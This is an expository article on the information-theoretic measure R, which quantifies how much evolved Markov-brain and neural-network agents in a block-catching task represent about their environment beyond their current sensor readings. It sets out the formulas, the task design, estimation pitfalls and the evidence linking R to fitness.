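# The representation measure R: how much evolved Markov-brain agents know about their environment beyond what they sense

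## What dispute was R meant to settle, and in what kind of agent is it measured?

R is a quantity from information theory that measures, in bits, how much an agent's internal states reveal about its environment beyond what its sensors register at the same moment. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. In this literature, an agent is a simulated body in a simulated world, together with the small network that steers it. Marstaller, Hintze and Adami published a first version of the measure in 2010 and set it out in full in *The Evolution of Representation in Simple Cognitive Networks* (2013), which was available as a preprint in 2012.

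*Information-theoretic Neuro-correlates Boost Evolution of Cognitive Systems* (Schossau, Adami and Hintze, 2018) informally describes R as what a brain knows about its world "with its eyes closed". The phrase is useful but slightly inaccurate, because the sensors stay on. R, written I(E:M|S), measures the information that the internal states M add about the environment E, given the current readings of the sensors S. "Knows" here means only that the internal states vary with the state of the world, so an observer who could read them could predict something about that world.

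### The dispute over representation

Much of cognitive science explains intelligent behaviour by internal models that represent the environment and that the organism consults when it acts. The roboticist Rodney Brooks doubted that artificial intelligence needed them. In *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991), he proposed building a robot from independent activity producers that run in parallel, each connected directly to the world through perception and action. His "subsumption architecture" stacks layers of behaviour, and no central processor holds a symbolic description of the surroundings. He reported that mobile robots built this way worked without supervision in ordinary offices.

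Marstaller and colleagues shared this programme's aim of a moving body in a changing world, with action and perception closely coupled. But they objected that the approach had reached roughly the level of an insect and, twenty years on, seemed to have stalled. Each added layer made the engineering harder. More importantly, in their view, robots without representations could handle only problems that are not "representation-hungry".

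The label "representation-hungry" comes from the philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio, in *Doing without representing?* (1994). As Marstaller and colleagues use it, a problem is representation-hungry if solving it takes information about the past, or knowledge about the present context that the senses do not supply. Returning to where a light used to be is such a problem, while steering towards a visible light is not. Many people in the field now accept that an organism can deal with what is in front of it without internal models, and see the difficulty in thought about what is absent. Some philosophers dispute that difficulty too, arguing that representation-hungry problems do not necessarily limit what representation-free theories can explain.

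Such a dispute is hard to settle while the two sides mean different things by "representation". A bare correlation between inner and outer states is too weak a criterion because, as Clark had pointed out, it can come from purely reactive behaviour, where the agent responds only to its current sensor readings. The philosopher John Haugeland had a stricter idea, that a representation stands in for something in the environment that the perceptual system no longer reflects. Marstaller and colleagues illustrate the difference with a digital camera. The chip maps the scene one-to-one onto the camera's internal state, so the correlation is about as good as it could be. But the sensor input fully determines that state, the picture doesn't change how the camera will respond later, and the camera has no goals that would make one feature of the scene matter more than another. To exclude such cases,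 they count only the information that internal states carry about relevant features of the world beyond what the sensors carry. One consequence, which they take from Haugeland, is that a representation can be wrong. For example, a remembered block may have moved. They treat the sensors, by contrast, as always correlating truthfully with the environment.

This definition covers symbols, but also the on-or-off state of a single node, provided somebody can measure it. Brooks objected more narrowly to explicit descriptions that pass between a system's modules or sit in a central processor. A robot could therefore fit his design and still have an R above zero if one of its layers kept a trace of something it had sensed earlier. R bears most directly on whether competent agents need to carry information that their senses do not currently provide, and much less on what format that information should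 have.

Marstaller and colleagues evolved their agents instead of designing them, which matters because an engineer who writes a map into a robot learns nothing about whether robots need maps. If networks start out random and selection depends only on performance, any representation that appears is there because it helped or because it came along with something that did. Evolved networks are notoriously hard to understand, which is another reason to want a measure that doesn't require understanding the circuit first.

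### Markov brains

The controller in most of this work is a Markov brain, a network in which logic gates connect nodes that hold a 0 or a 1. The name comes from hidden Markov models, the statistical models on which the technique is based. For the block-catching task, Marstaller and colleagues used 16 nodes: four sensors, two motors, and ten hidden nodes that neither take input from the world nor move the agent, but can hold information from one step to the next.

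*Markov Brains* (Hintze, Edlund and colleagues, 2017) describes the operating cycle. At each time step, the simulation calculates what the agent's sensors detect and writes the values into the sensor nodes. All gates then read their input nodes at once and write their results into their output nodes, which produces the full set of node values for the next time step. The simulation reads the two motor nodes and moves the agent one unit right for 01, one unit left for 10, and not at all for 00 or 11. A gate may write into a sensor node, but this has no effect because new sensor readings overwrite the value at the next step. Gates may also read the motor nodes, which gives the network access to its own last move.

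Each gate is a lookup table that gives the probability of each output pattern for each input pattern. A gate with three inputs and two outputs has eight possible input patterns and four possible output patterns, so its table has 32 entries. In general the output is random, but in the block-catching experiments every row contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros. This makes the gate deterministic, and it can implement any logic rule with up to four inputs and four outputs, such as AND or XOR. When several gates write to the same binary node, early versions of the software combined their outputs with OR, so the node was set to 1 if any gate wrote a 1.

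The state of the network at one step depends only on the step before, so the network can have memory only through its wiring. *Flies as Ship Captains?* (2016), a study of collision avoidance with the same kind of network, explains that a node returns to 0 after firing, so the network has to maintain a value actively. Usually, a node does this by writing back into itself. For example, a gate can read one sensor and one hidden node, compute OR, and write the result into that same hidden node. When the sensor fires once, the hidden node turns on, and its own 1 turns it on again at every later step, even after the sensor turns off. A gate with a further input can switch the node off. The value can also travel through a second node and back, as *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?* (2019) notes. These loops allow an agent to have an R above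 zero that reflects its own past.

A genome specifies all of this. It is a string of whole numbers between 0 and 255, which the software scans for "start codons", the value 42 followed by 213. Each start codon marks the beginning of a gene, which encodes one gate. The next two positions set how many inputs and outputs the gate has, the following ones set which nodes it reads and writes, and the rest fill in its table. The gate with three inputs and two outputs takes 39 positions after the start codon: two for the counts, five for the addresses and 32 for the table. Each gene reserves 256 positions for its table, enough for the largest gate allowed, so a mutation can add or remove an input without scrambling the remaining logic. Anything outside a gene has no effect until a mutation creates a start codon there.

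Start codons are deliberately rare. Any two neighbouring positions have a 1 in 65,536 chance of forming one, so a random genome of 5,000 positions would contain a gate only about one time in thirteen. Marstaller and colleagues therefore inserted four start codons at arbitrary places in every initial genome, so evolution started with at least four random gates.

### The comparison network

R would be of limited interest if it applied only to Markov brains. The experiment was therefore repeated with an artificial neural network with the same 16 nodes. Its hidden nodes take any value between −1 and 1, and its gates do arithmetic instead of logic. Each gate multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, and applies the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), an S-shaped function that maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. If two gates write to the same node, their sums are added before tanh is applied.

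Conventional neural networks have fixed layers, and training changes only the weights. In this study's networks, the wiring evolves as well. A gate may connect any nodes to any others, and mutations can add or delete gates. The genome is laid out much like that of a Markov brain. Marstaller and colleagues chose this design because in an earlier trial, whose data they do not show, networks with fixed wiring kept a nearly constant R even while they improved at the task. The evolved networks still differ from Markov brains in what a single gate can compute. For instance, one logic gate can implement XOR, but a single weighted sum followed by tanh cannot.

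### The block-catching task

The agent sits on the bottom row of a grid 20 units wide and 20 high, and can move one unit sideways per time step. The grid's left and right edges are joined. Blocks fall from the top one at a time. Each block moves down one row and sideways one column per time step, always in the same direction. The agent should catch blocks two units wide and avoid blocks four units wide. It catches a block if the two overlap by at least one unit at time step 20.

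Researchers call the task active categorical perception, in which the agent has to sort objects into categories and its own movements determine what it sees of them. Randall Beer devised the original in the 1990s, with circles and diamonds that fell straight down. Marstaller and colleagues adopted modifications that van Dartel and colleagues suggested in 2005, and doubled the height of the arena to give the agent more time to judge the block's direction. A block that falls diagonally does not land below the place where the agent first detects it, so the agent must also predict where it will land.

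The agent's body makes the task hard. It is six units wide, with two upward-looking sensors at each end and a two-unit gap in the middle that senses nothing. A sensor reads 1 if part of a block is above it at any height, and 0 otherwise. Only eight readings can occur. For each reading, the table gives the number of horizontal positions (out of 20) in which a block of either size produces it. These counts follow from the widths alone.

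| Sensor reading, left to right | Small block | Large block |
|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 14 | 11 |
| 1000 | 1 | 1 |
| 1100 | 1 | 3 |
| 0100 | 1 | 0 |
| 0110 | 0 | 1 |
| 0010 | 1 | 0 |
| 0011 | 1 | 3 |
| 0001 | 1 | 1 |

The readings 0100 and 0010 occur only with a small block, and 0110 only with a large one. The other five readings can occur with either size. A small block can fit entirely in the gap, which gives the same reading as no block overhead. The agent can't tell from any single reading which way the block is moving.

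An agent can infer more from two consecutive readings than from one. Suppose it reads 1100 and stands still. If the next reading is 0100, the block is small and moving right. If it is 1000, the block is moving left but may be of either size. If it is 1100 again, the block is large but its direction is still unknown, so the agent has to keep watching. Each of these inferences depends on the earlier reading, which the sensors no longer hold. An agent that moves must also account for its own last step, because it sees no change if it keeps pace with the block.

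Marstaller and colleagues conclude that only an agent with memory can solve the task, and Schossau and colleagues also write that a purely reactive machine cannot. The geometry makes this plausible, but the evidence is thin, because the 2012 preprint refers to data that it does not show, and Schossau and colleagues cite the 2013 paper. By contrast, according to Marstaller and colleagues, a network in Beer's original task could make its prediction without memory once it had settled into a state that stood for one of the two categories.

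Every agent faces all 80 trials, one for each combination of 20 starting columns, two block sizes and two directions. Varying the agent's own starting place would add no new trials, because the world wraps around and only the distance between agent and block matters. *The structure of evolved representations across different substrates for artificial intelligence* (Hintze, Kirkpatrick and Adami, 2018) compared three kinds of network using a later version of the task, with the same agent body and the same sizes to catch and avoid. The world in this version is 16 units wide and 32 high, which makes 64 trials and gives the agent 32 steps to watch each block.

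### Evolution and the line of descent

Marstaller and colleagues evolved the agents with a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. They kept a population of 100 genomes and tested each on all 80 trials. An agent's fitness is the fraction of trials it gets right, by catching a small block or avoiding a large one. For selection they converted this into a steeper score, which starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1.1 for every correct outcome and divided by 1.1 for every error. An agent that avoids every block gets 40 right and 40 wrong and scores 1, while a perfect agent scores about 2,048. Turning one error into a success raises the score by 21 per cent at any level of skill, so selection still favours small improvements in agents that are nearly perfect.

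Genomes enter the next generation with a probability proportional to their score. The best one has no guaranteed place, and luck can eliminate it. Copies then mutate in three ways:

- Each position has a 0.5 per cent chance of changing to a random value, which comes to about 25 changes in a genome of 5,000 positions.
- With a probability of 5 per cent, a stretch of 256 to 512 positions is duplicated and lands at a random place in the genome. The copy may contain a whole working gate, which later mutations can alter while the original goes on doing its job.
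- With a probability of 2 per cent, a stretch of the same length disappears.

Genomes tend to grow because duplications outnumber deletions, but their length stays between 1,024 and 20,000 positions. Marstaller and colleagues made 200 independent runs of 10,000 generations for each type of network.

Marstaller and colleagues did not allow genomes to exchange parts, so every genome has exactly one parent. The most successful agent at the end of a run can therefore be traced back, parent by parent, to the random genome that started the run. This line of descent contains, in order, every mutation that went into the final agent. The choice of end point hardly matters, because the ancestries of other members of the final population soon merge into the same line. The line leaves out lineages that died out, so a trend along it is a trend among the ancestors of survivors. For each agent on each of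 the 200 lines, the researchers ran the task again, recorded the state of all 16 nodes and of the environment throughout, and calculated R from the frequencies in those records.

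## What exactly does R measure, and how is it calculated?

Suppose an observer reads an agent's sensors to work out the state of its environment. Some uncertainty will usually remain, and reading the agent's memory as well may reduce it. R is the size of that reduction in bits, averaged over everything the agent encounters.

### Entropy and shared information

Entropy measures how uncertain an observer is about a variable. If X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

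H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where the sum runs over all possible values of X. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads three times in four has an entropy of 0.81 bits, since someone who always guesses heads will usually be right, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of 0. A variable with n possible values has at most log₂ n bits of entropy, which it reaches when all the values are equally likely.

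The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. It equals H(X,Y) − H(Y), where H(X,Y) is the entropy of X and Y taken together. A particular value of Y can increase the uncertainty about X, but on average knowing Y never does.

Mutual information is the amount of uncertainty about X that Y removes:

I(X:Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y).

Mutual information is the same in both directions. It is zero only if X and Y are statistically independent, so unlike an ordinary correlation coefficient, it picks up any kind of statistical relationship. A node that is 0 for every large block and 1 for every small one carries as much information as a node that does the reverse, because the coding doesn't matter.

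Conditional mutual information is the same reduction for an observer who already knows a third variable, Z:

I(X:Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z).

### From shared information to R

R applies this last formula to the environment E, the memory M and the sensors S:

R = I(E:M|S) = H(E|S) − H(E|S,M).

Marstaller and colleagues arrive at the same quantity by subtraction. They begin with all the information that memory shares with the environment and remove the part that the sensors share too:

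R = I(E:M) − I(E:M:S).

The two formulas for R always agree because the three-way term I(E:M:S) is defined as I(E:M) − I(E:M|S). The papers illustrate R with three overlapping circles, where R is the part of the overlap between E and M that lies outside S. This picture works as long as the middle region, I(E:M:S), is positive. But this term can be negative, as Schossau and colleagues point out, and R is then larger than the whole overlap between E and M.

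For the actual computation, Marstaller and colleagues used a longer expression:

R = [H(E) + H(S) + H(M) − H(E,S,M)] − I(S:E) − I(S:M).

The part in square brackets is the total correlation, which adds up all the statistical dependence among the three variables. (The 2013 paper describes it as the information that all three share, a description that fits I(E:M:S) better.) Kirkpatrick (2021), in *Optimizing for Mental Representations in the Evolution of Artificial Cognitive Systems*, wrote out the two mutual informations and found that most of the terms cancel, which leaves four entropies:

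R = H(S,E) + H(S,M) − H(S) − H(E,S,M).

This needs fewer operations and leaves less room for rounding error. The definition also follows directly, because H(S,E) − H(S) = H(E|S) and H(E,S,M) − H(S,M) = H(E|S,M).

R is never negative, because reading the memory cannot make the observer more uncertain on average. It also cannot exceed H(E|S), the uncertainty about the environment that remains when the sensor states are known. Conditional mutual information is symmetric in E and M, so R cannot exceed H(M|S) either. R is therefore 0 if the current sensor reading fully determines the memory, and a small memory limits R to a low value. Albantakis (2017), in *A Tale of Two Animats*, applied the second limit to evolved Markov brains with two hidden nodes and two motor nodes, which can represent at most 4 bits. She also noted that the networks in the 2013 study, with ten hidden nodes, reached only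 about 0.6 bits, far below what their number of nodes would allow.

### Four kinds of memory in the same small world

Suppose the environment E is a fair bit and a single sensor S reports it correctly three times in four. The sensor leaves 0.81 bits of the original 1 bit of uncertainty, so I(E:S) = 0.19 bits and R can't exceed 0.81 bits. The table gives the results for four memories.

| What the memory M holds | I(E:M) | I(E:M:S) | R |
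|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the current sensor reading | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0 |
| E itself | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| An independent reading, also correct 3 times in 4 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| E XOR S, which is 1 when the sensor is wrong | 0 | −0.81 | 0.81 |

The copy corresponds to the digital camera, because an observer who has read the sensor learns nothing more from it. A memory that holds E exactly removes all the uncertainty that the sensor left. So does a memory that always holds the opposite of E, because an observer can invert it. R therefore falls only when the memory's errors are unpredictable.

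Counting cases gives the 0.14 bits for the independent reading. In a typical run of 32 time steps, sensor and memory are both right 18 times, only the sensor is right 6 times, only the memory is right 6 times, and both are wrong twice. They agree in 20 of the 32 steps, and when they agree they are right nine times in ten, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about E. In the other 12 steps they disagree, which leaves a full bit. The average uncertainty is 0.67 bits, compared with 0.81 for the sensor alone, a difference of 0.14. Kirkpatrick's formula gives the same answer, 1.81 + 1.95 − 1 − 2.62 = 0.14. A second reading of the same quality therefore adds less than the first, because the two partly repeat each other.

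The XOR memory records whether the sensor is currently right. On its own it gives no information about E, because the sensor is equally reliable whether E is 0 or 1. Combined with the sensor reading, it determines E completely, so its R is as high as that of a memory that stores E itself.

### Does it matter that R counts synergy?

Information that two variables give only in combination is called synergy. Partial information decomposition, a method of splitting up what several variables reveal about another, makes its role in R explicit. It divides what S and M together reveal about E into four parts: what only S gives, what only M gives, what each of them gives on its own (redundancy), and what they give only together (synergy). I(E:M) contains M's own part and the redundancy. Conditioning on S removes the redundancy and adds the synergy, so

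R = (what only M gives) + synergy,

and I(E:M:S) is redundancy minus synergy. A negative three-way term therefore means that synergy is the larger of the two.

In the XOR example, I(E:M) is zero, so M's own part and the redundancy must both be zero, and all 0.81 bits are synergy. When M holds E itself, all 0.81 bits are M's own. For the independent reading, redundancy exceeds synergy by 0.05 bits, but a researcher has to add a definition of redundancy to find the exact split, because there are four unknown parts and only three measurable quantities: I(E:M), I(E:S) and the information that S and M together give about E.

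Synergy arises in the block-catching task, as it does in XOR, as soon as an agent remembers what it has just sensed. Suppose an agent stands still and uses four hidden nodes to store its previous sensor reading. Over the 20 starting columns, every reading occurs equally often with blocks that move left and blocks that move right, so neither the current reading nor the stored one alone gives any information about direction. Together, they determine the direction in 28 of the 80 equally likely combinations of position, size and direction at any step after the first. In the other 52, the sensors either detected nothing at both steps or gave the same reading twice, and left and right remain equally likely. For the concept of direction, I(E:M) is therefore 0 while R is 28/80 = 0.35 bits, all of it synergy.

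Evolved agents move, so their figures will differ, but they seem to show the same pattern. Hintze and colleagues write that the three-way term is "for the most part *negative*". If so, synergy between memory and sensors generally outweighs redundancy in these agents, and R is usually higher than I(E:M). The remark comes without figures, however, and the 2013 paper does not plot the term.

This makes R misleading as a measure of "what a brain knows with its eyes closed", because the XOR memory would be useless with the sensors off, and so would the stored reading as a guide to direction. But the sensors stay on, and a single gate can combine a sensor with a hidden node, so the agent can use synergistic information in one step. Synergy belongs in the total when the question is whether competent agents must carry information that their senses do not currently provide, since a reactive agent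 could not access it. It would still help if studies reported I(E:M) alongside R, because both can be calculated from the same counts and the difference between them shows the balance of synergy and redundancy.

### The choice of E

Researchers can simply read the sensors and the memory off the network, but they have to construct E. Marstaller and colleagues count 1,600 possible states of the block-catching world, 20 time steps for each of the 80 starting conditions. They did not expect agents to tell all of these apart, so they reduced the world to four yes-or-no concepts:

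- E0: whether at least one sensor is active
- E1: whether the block is to the left or to the right of the agent
- E2: whether the block is small or large
- E3: whether the block is moving left or right

E1 needs a rule for ties, because the world wraps around. A block centred over the agent counts as left, and a block exactly ten units away counts as right.

Each concept has its own R. For size, it is I(E2:M|S), which measures how much memory adds about that one feature. R can also be calculated for a single node. For example, I(E1:M12|S) is the information that node 12 holds about the side the block is on. Tables of these values, with one row per concept and one column per node, are used to calculate smearedness, which measures how much information is mixed within nodes or spread over them.

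These smaller values do not have to add up to the R of the whole network. For example, a still agent might have a node that is on only for a large block moving right or a small block moving left. This node carries one bit about the combination of size and direction, but by itself it does not reduce uncertainty about size. Similarly, Marstaller and colleagues point out that a pair of nodes can represent more about a feature than the sum of what each node represents separately. This synergy arises within the memory and is distinct from the synergy between memory and sensors.

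E0 has a problem. If the sensor reading is known, then so is whether any sensor is active. H(E0|S) is therefore 0, and when E, S and M all come from the same time step, E0 can add nothing to R in any agent. The 2013 paper nonetheless defines a separate R for E0, labelled "hit", and includes it among the four concepts whose representation it plots node by node. With the definition in the paper's own table, that value has to be zero everywhere. (The argument no longer holds for the time-shifted versions of R, which take E from an earlier step than S.)

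Kirkpatrick dropped this concept and kept the other three, as Hintze and colleagues had done. His reason was that agents typically do not evolve representations of it. But he describes it differently, as whether the agent is currently under the block. A small block can go undetected in the gap between the sensors, but for an agent that stands still, the sensors leave only 0.15 bits of uncertainty about whether a block is overhead. Under either description, then, a value near zero is weak evidence of what evolution favoured.

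Without E0, the environment has three bits. Kirkpatrick uses 3.0 bits, the largest value that I(E:M) can take, as the maximum when he scales R. H(E|S) is a tighter limit on R. For a still agent in the 20-column world, it is 2.50 bits, with one bit for direction and 1.50 for size and side together.

Every value of R thus depends on a list of features that someone chose in advance. Marstaller and colleagues acknowledge that their list reflects a bias in what they believe matters, and that it underestimates what an agent could discover. Adding features to E can never lower R, so an R calculated from a few concepts is a minimum for what the memory contains about the world as a whole. R can also include information that is irrelevant to the task. Kirkpatrick gives the example of blocks in two colours when only size determines which ones to catch. Including colour in E would credit an agent for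 information that does not help it. Albantakis goes further, arguing that because an outside observer must select the features, R describes information that is meaningful to the investigator and leaves open whether it means anything to the agent.

### Counting states

The recording of one agent over all its trials is a list of 1,600 records, one per time step. A program can count how often each sensor pattern S, each pair of S and E, each pair of S and M, and each combination of all three occurs. Dividing these counts by 1,600 gives probabilities. From these, the program can calculate the four entropies in Kirkpatrick's formula, and then R.

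The result is exact, rather than an estimate, if the gates are deterministic, the network starts every trial in the same state, and the trials cover every starting condition. A second run would then produce the same list of combinations, and any combination missing from it cannot occur in the task. Kirkpatrick nevertheless calls the counts an approximation, because an agent visits only some of the possible states during its lifetime. Marstaller and colleagues likewise note that they assign a probability of zero to combinations that never occurred but could in principle. This caution is justified if R is meant to describe how the agent would fare in a wider range of situations, but the counts are complete for the 80 trials themselves.

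Kirkpatrick evolved some agents with probabilistic gates and others with random sensor errors. With such randomness, the counts give only estimates, and estimates of R from limited data tend to be too high. Twelve binary nodes have up to 4,096 joint states, more than the number of records. If the records are spread so thinly that most combinations of S and M occur only once, each combination will seem to determine E perfectly. The estimate of H(E|S,M) then drops towards zero, and R rises towards its ceiling even if the memory is pure noise. Researchers can reduce the error by pooling repeated runs. They can also check for it by shuffling the memory states among records with the same sensor reading and recalculating R, since any R that remains is an artefact.

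Testing an agent on only some of the trials can instead make R too low. In one set of experiments, Kirkpatrick calculated both fitness and R from random subsets as small as a single trial. Within one trial the block has only one size and one direction, so neither concept has any entropy in the record, and remembering both perfectly adds nothing to the agent's R.

### Networks with continuous values

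The comparison network's hidden nodes are not binary, and their exact values might rarely repeat. Marstaller and colleagues therefore convert each value to a bit before counting. Values below 0 become 0, and all others become 1.

The paper argues that this conversion does not bias R. Recording a continuous variable to a precision of n bits adds roughly n bits to its entropy. In the formula for R, the amounts added for E, S and M each appear as often with a plus sign as with a minus sign, so they cancel. This argument is correct for very fine divisions, and the paper states that the match is exact only in that limit. But the conversion makes a single cut at zero, which is the coarsest division possible. For example, a node that takes the value 0.2 for small blocks and 0.9 for large ones distinguishes the sizes perfectly, but the conversion turns both values into 1, so the node's R is 0.

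Merging different memory states can only remove information, so if the counts are otherwise exact, R calculated from the binary states is a lower limit on R for the continuous network. Markov brains evolved a higher R than the comparison networks, and part of that gap could come from the conversion to binary, which removes no information from Markov brains because their nodes are already binary. Marstaller and colleagues instead attributed the gap to the difference in fitness, arguing that the conversion could not have introduced a bias.

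### What counts as memory

The studies also differ in which nodes they include in M. In the 2013 paper, M consists of the ten hidden nodes and the two motor nodes, while Hintze and colleagues and Kirkpatrick use only the hidden nodes. One reason to include the motor nodes is that other gates in a Markov brain can read them, and Marstaller and colleagues note that they can serve as memory. However, a motor node also holds the agent's latest decision. If the agent tends to move towards small blocks and away from large ones, its motor state will carry information about the block even if no hidden node does.

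Adding nodes to M can never lower R, so the 2013 definition gives a value at least as high as the later one for the same agent. This difference alone means that values from the different studies are not directly comparable, and the studies also used arenas of different sizes.

### Where the information comes from

R excludes what the sensors register now, but in a deterministic network almost everything it counts came through the sensors earlier. If the network starts each trial in a fixed state, its state at any later step depends only on the sensor readings since the start. R at that step is therefore at most the information about the environment that all the earlier readings add to the current one.

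There are some exceptions. A set of gates can count time steps without any sensor input, and the count carries information about E if the agent's situation changes in a regular way during a trial. For instance, a skilled agent tends to end up beneath small blocks and away from large ones. A network with probabilistic gates can also make random moves, which change where the block is relative to the agent. A node that records such a move holds information about E that no sensor supplied. Finally, if the network kept its state between trials and the trials always came in the same order, traces of an earlier block could predict the next one.

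R can be positive even when an agent's memory reaches back only one time step. A memory that copies the current sensor reading has an R of 0, but a hidden node in a Markov brain cannot hold such a copy, because a gate takes one time step to write what it has read. A node wired to copy a sensor therefore always holds the previous reading. The still agent described above had this kind of memory, which held 0.35 bits about direction with no loop to maintain a value and no processing of what was stored. Motor nodes lag in the same way. If M includes them, as in the 2013 paper, even a reactive agent with no hidden nodes can have an R above zero, because its motors still show its response to the previous reading. A small positive R can therefore come from a wire that delays a signal by one step, and does not by itself show whether the agent uses that signal.

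## Does R rise as the agents evolve to do better?

A wire that delays a signal by one step already gives an agent some R, so a positive value means little without a baseline. Marstaller and colleagues therefore first measured how much R a network has by chance. They generated 100,000 random Markov brains and 100,000 random neural networks and recorded the fitness and R of each. The distributions of fitness and R did not differ between the two types, and networks with high fitness were very rare in both.

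An agent that ignores its sensors gets exactly 36 of the 80 trials right, a poor fitness of 0.45, no matter how it moves. It makes the same moves in every trial, so over the 20 starting columns the block ends up once in each of the 20 possible places relative to the agent. A small block overlaps the agent's six-unit body in seven of those places and a large block in nine, so the agent catches 35 per cent of the small blocks and avoids 55 per cent of the large ones.

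The random networks are a less satisfactory baseline for R, because most have only about four gates. If each gate has two or three outputs, and each output is equally likely to go to any node, about half of the twelve hidden and motor nodes never receive a signal. These nodes stay at 0 and add nothing to R. Genomes tend to grow during evolution, so evolved networks can have many more gates. More of their nodes would then vary, and R could rise for that reason alone. The size of this effect could be measured by letting genomes mutate for 10,000 generations without selection, but Marstaller and colleagues report no such control.

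### Two hundred runs of each type

Average fitness rose in both the Markov brains and the neural networks over the 10,000 generations, and the Markov brains ended up significantly fitter. In 18 of the 200 Markov-brain runs, the final agent made no mistakes. The best agent from the 200 neural-network runs was right in 77 of the 80 trials.

This doesn't show that Markov brains are better in general. The neural networks' average fitness was still rising when the runs ended, so longer runs might have closed part of the gap. Marstaller and colleagues also warn against comparing how fast the two types evolve. Both mutated at the same rate, but changing an entry in a logic table is quite different from changing a weight, and the best mutation rate for one type may not suit the other.

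R rose much as fitness did in both types of agent, and the Markov brains ended with significantly higher R. The paper shows these values only as curves, on a scale from 0 to 0.8 bits. The figure of about 0.6 bits given earlier comes from Albantakis.

For comparison, the still agent described earlier uses four hidden nodes to store its previous sensor reading. Calculated over all 80 combinations of position, size and direction, this memory lowers the uncertainty about the block's side, size and direction from 2.50 bits to 1.94 bits at any step after the first. The agent's R is therefore 0.56 bits, almost as high as in the evolved networks, although it never moves and gets only 36 trials right. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because evolved agents move, which changes what their sensors leave uncertain. But 0.6 bits is not a lot of memory, and an R of that size is not enough to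 conclude that an agent is good at the task.

### Two claims that are easy to merge

The claim that R rises with fitness can mean that both increase over the generations within a lineage, or that among agents that have evolved for equally long, the fitter ones have more R. Neither implies the other. For example, children's height and vocabulary both increase as they grow up, but among children of the same age, the taller ones don't necessarily know more words.

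The curves support the first claim for both types of network, at least on average. R may still have fallen in some of the 200 lines, and the averaged curves do not show how many.

For the second claim, Marstaller and colleagues calculated Spearman's rank correlation between fitness and R across the final agents of the 200 runs. This correlation is 1 if two rankings agree perfectly and around 0 if they are unrelated. It was 0.55 (P = 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁷) for Markov brains. For neural networks it was −0.10 (P = 0.15), which is not distinguishable from zero.

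With 200 replicates, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the second result extends from about −0.24 to 0.04, so a correlation close to that of the Markov brains is very unlikely. For the Markov brains, a coefficient of 0.55 means that the ranking by R accounts for only about 30 per cent of the variation in the ranking by fitness. The number of gates might also contribute to this correlation, if lineages with larger networks tended to gain both more R and more fitness.

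The 2013 definition of M could also explain part of the correlation. It includes the motor nodes, so better behaviour can raise R directly. But the same definition was used for the neural networks, where R and fitness were unrelated, which suggests that this effect is not large. R also rose in later studies that left out the motor nodes.

Marstaller and colleagues nevertheless conclude that R increases with fitness during evolution "independent of the system used". This holds for averages over time in the two systems whose curves they show, but not for the final neural-network agents. The conclusion also conflicts with their earlier trial, in which networks with fixed wiring improved while their R stayed nearly constant. Without the data from that trial, it isn't clear how much those networks improved or whether their R was high or low.

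They also write that R should predict an agent's long-term adaptive success. A correlation between R and fitness at the end of a run does not test this, because both are measured at the same moment. One could test it by checking whether R at an early generation, say the thousandth, predicts final fitness better than early fitness does. The 200 lines of descent contain the data for this, but the paper doesn't include the analysis.

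### Why did the neural networks show no correlation?

Marstaller and colleagues speculate that the reason is what a single gate can compute. They describe the neural network's gate as effectively an AND over several inputs, whereas a Markov brain's gate can implement any logic rule. They suggest that neural networks therefore have more difficulty storing facts about the environment, while Markov brains form memories easily and use them efficiently to make good decisions.

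This could explain why the neural networks ended with less R and lower fitness, but it explains the missing correlation less convincingly. If memory was hard to form and the task requires it, the networks that formed more of it should have done better. R should then have correlated with fitness in neural networks too, perhaps even more strongly. The explanation could still work if R varied too little among the networks to correlate with fitness, but the paper doesn't report how much it varied.

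The argument is also partly circular. Marstaller and colleagues attribute the Markov brains' higher R to their higher fitness, and tentatively explain the higher fitness by better representation. Both may be true, since memory can improve behaviour and selection then preserves the memory. But something else has to explain why the two types differ in the first place.

A simpler explanation is that converting the neural networks' hidden values to binary loses more information in some networks than in others. The measured R would then be a noisy version of the true R and would correlate less strongly with fitness. Recalculating R with four or eight levels per node would test this.

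The neural networks may also have had enough information and differed in how well they used it. Hintze and colleagues suggested something similar for recurrent neural networks, which copy some of their outputs back into their inputs at every step. They argued that such a network probably holds some information about its environment by design and has to evolve ways to use it. A Markov brain must first evolve to carry the information. If so, R should track fitness only as long as a lack of information limits the agents. This would also explain the fixed-wiring networks, which could improve by making better use of the information they already held.

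A memory can also hold more information but be less useful. *When Does Less Information Pay?* (2026) gives an example with four world states, 00, 01, 10 and 11, in which the right answer depends only on the first digit. A memory that separates 00 and 01 from 10 and 11 holds one bit and always leads to the right answer. Another memory merges 00 with 10 but keeps 01 and 11 distinct. If all four states are equally likely, it holds 1.5 bits on average, but in half of all cases it doesn't determine the answer. Similarly, in the block-catching task, an agent that remembers which side the block is on but not its size can have a high R and still not know whether to catch it.

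### Do the internal states drive behaviour?

In all these explanations, R counts information whether or not the agent acts on it. *Use and usability* (2026) sorts the meanings of "representation" in several disciplines. Its least restrictive level includes any internal state that carries information about something, even if the state doesn't influence behaviour. R is stricter in that it excludes what the sensors currently show, but it also doesn't require the agent to use the information.

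Evidence of use has to come from another measurement, and Marstaller and colleagues took two. They started with predictive information, the information that the sensors at one time step provide about the motors at the next:

I_pred = I(S_t : A_t+1),

where A is the state of the two motor nodes. If an agent's moves depend only on what it senses, I_pred equals the whole entropy of its motors. In the Markov brains, predictive information rose at first and then fell over the rest of the run. In the neural networks it increased slightly overall. The early rise in the Markov brains would make sense if evolution first wired sensors to motors and only later found ways to involve memory, although the paper doesn't test this.

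The second quantity is the part of the motor entropy that the sensors leave unexplained:

H_unpred = H(A_t+1) − I_pred = H(A_t+1|S_t).

It can be at most 2 bits, because the two motor nodes have four possible states. It grew in both types of network, and more strongly in the Markov brains. Marstaller and colleagues infer that the better a network is adapted, the less its sensors determine its actions and the more its internal states do. They considered whether the motors might instead be responding to older sensor signals, but sensor nodes cannot store anything, so a delayed response would also have to pass through internal states.

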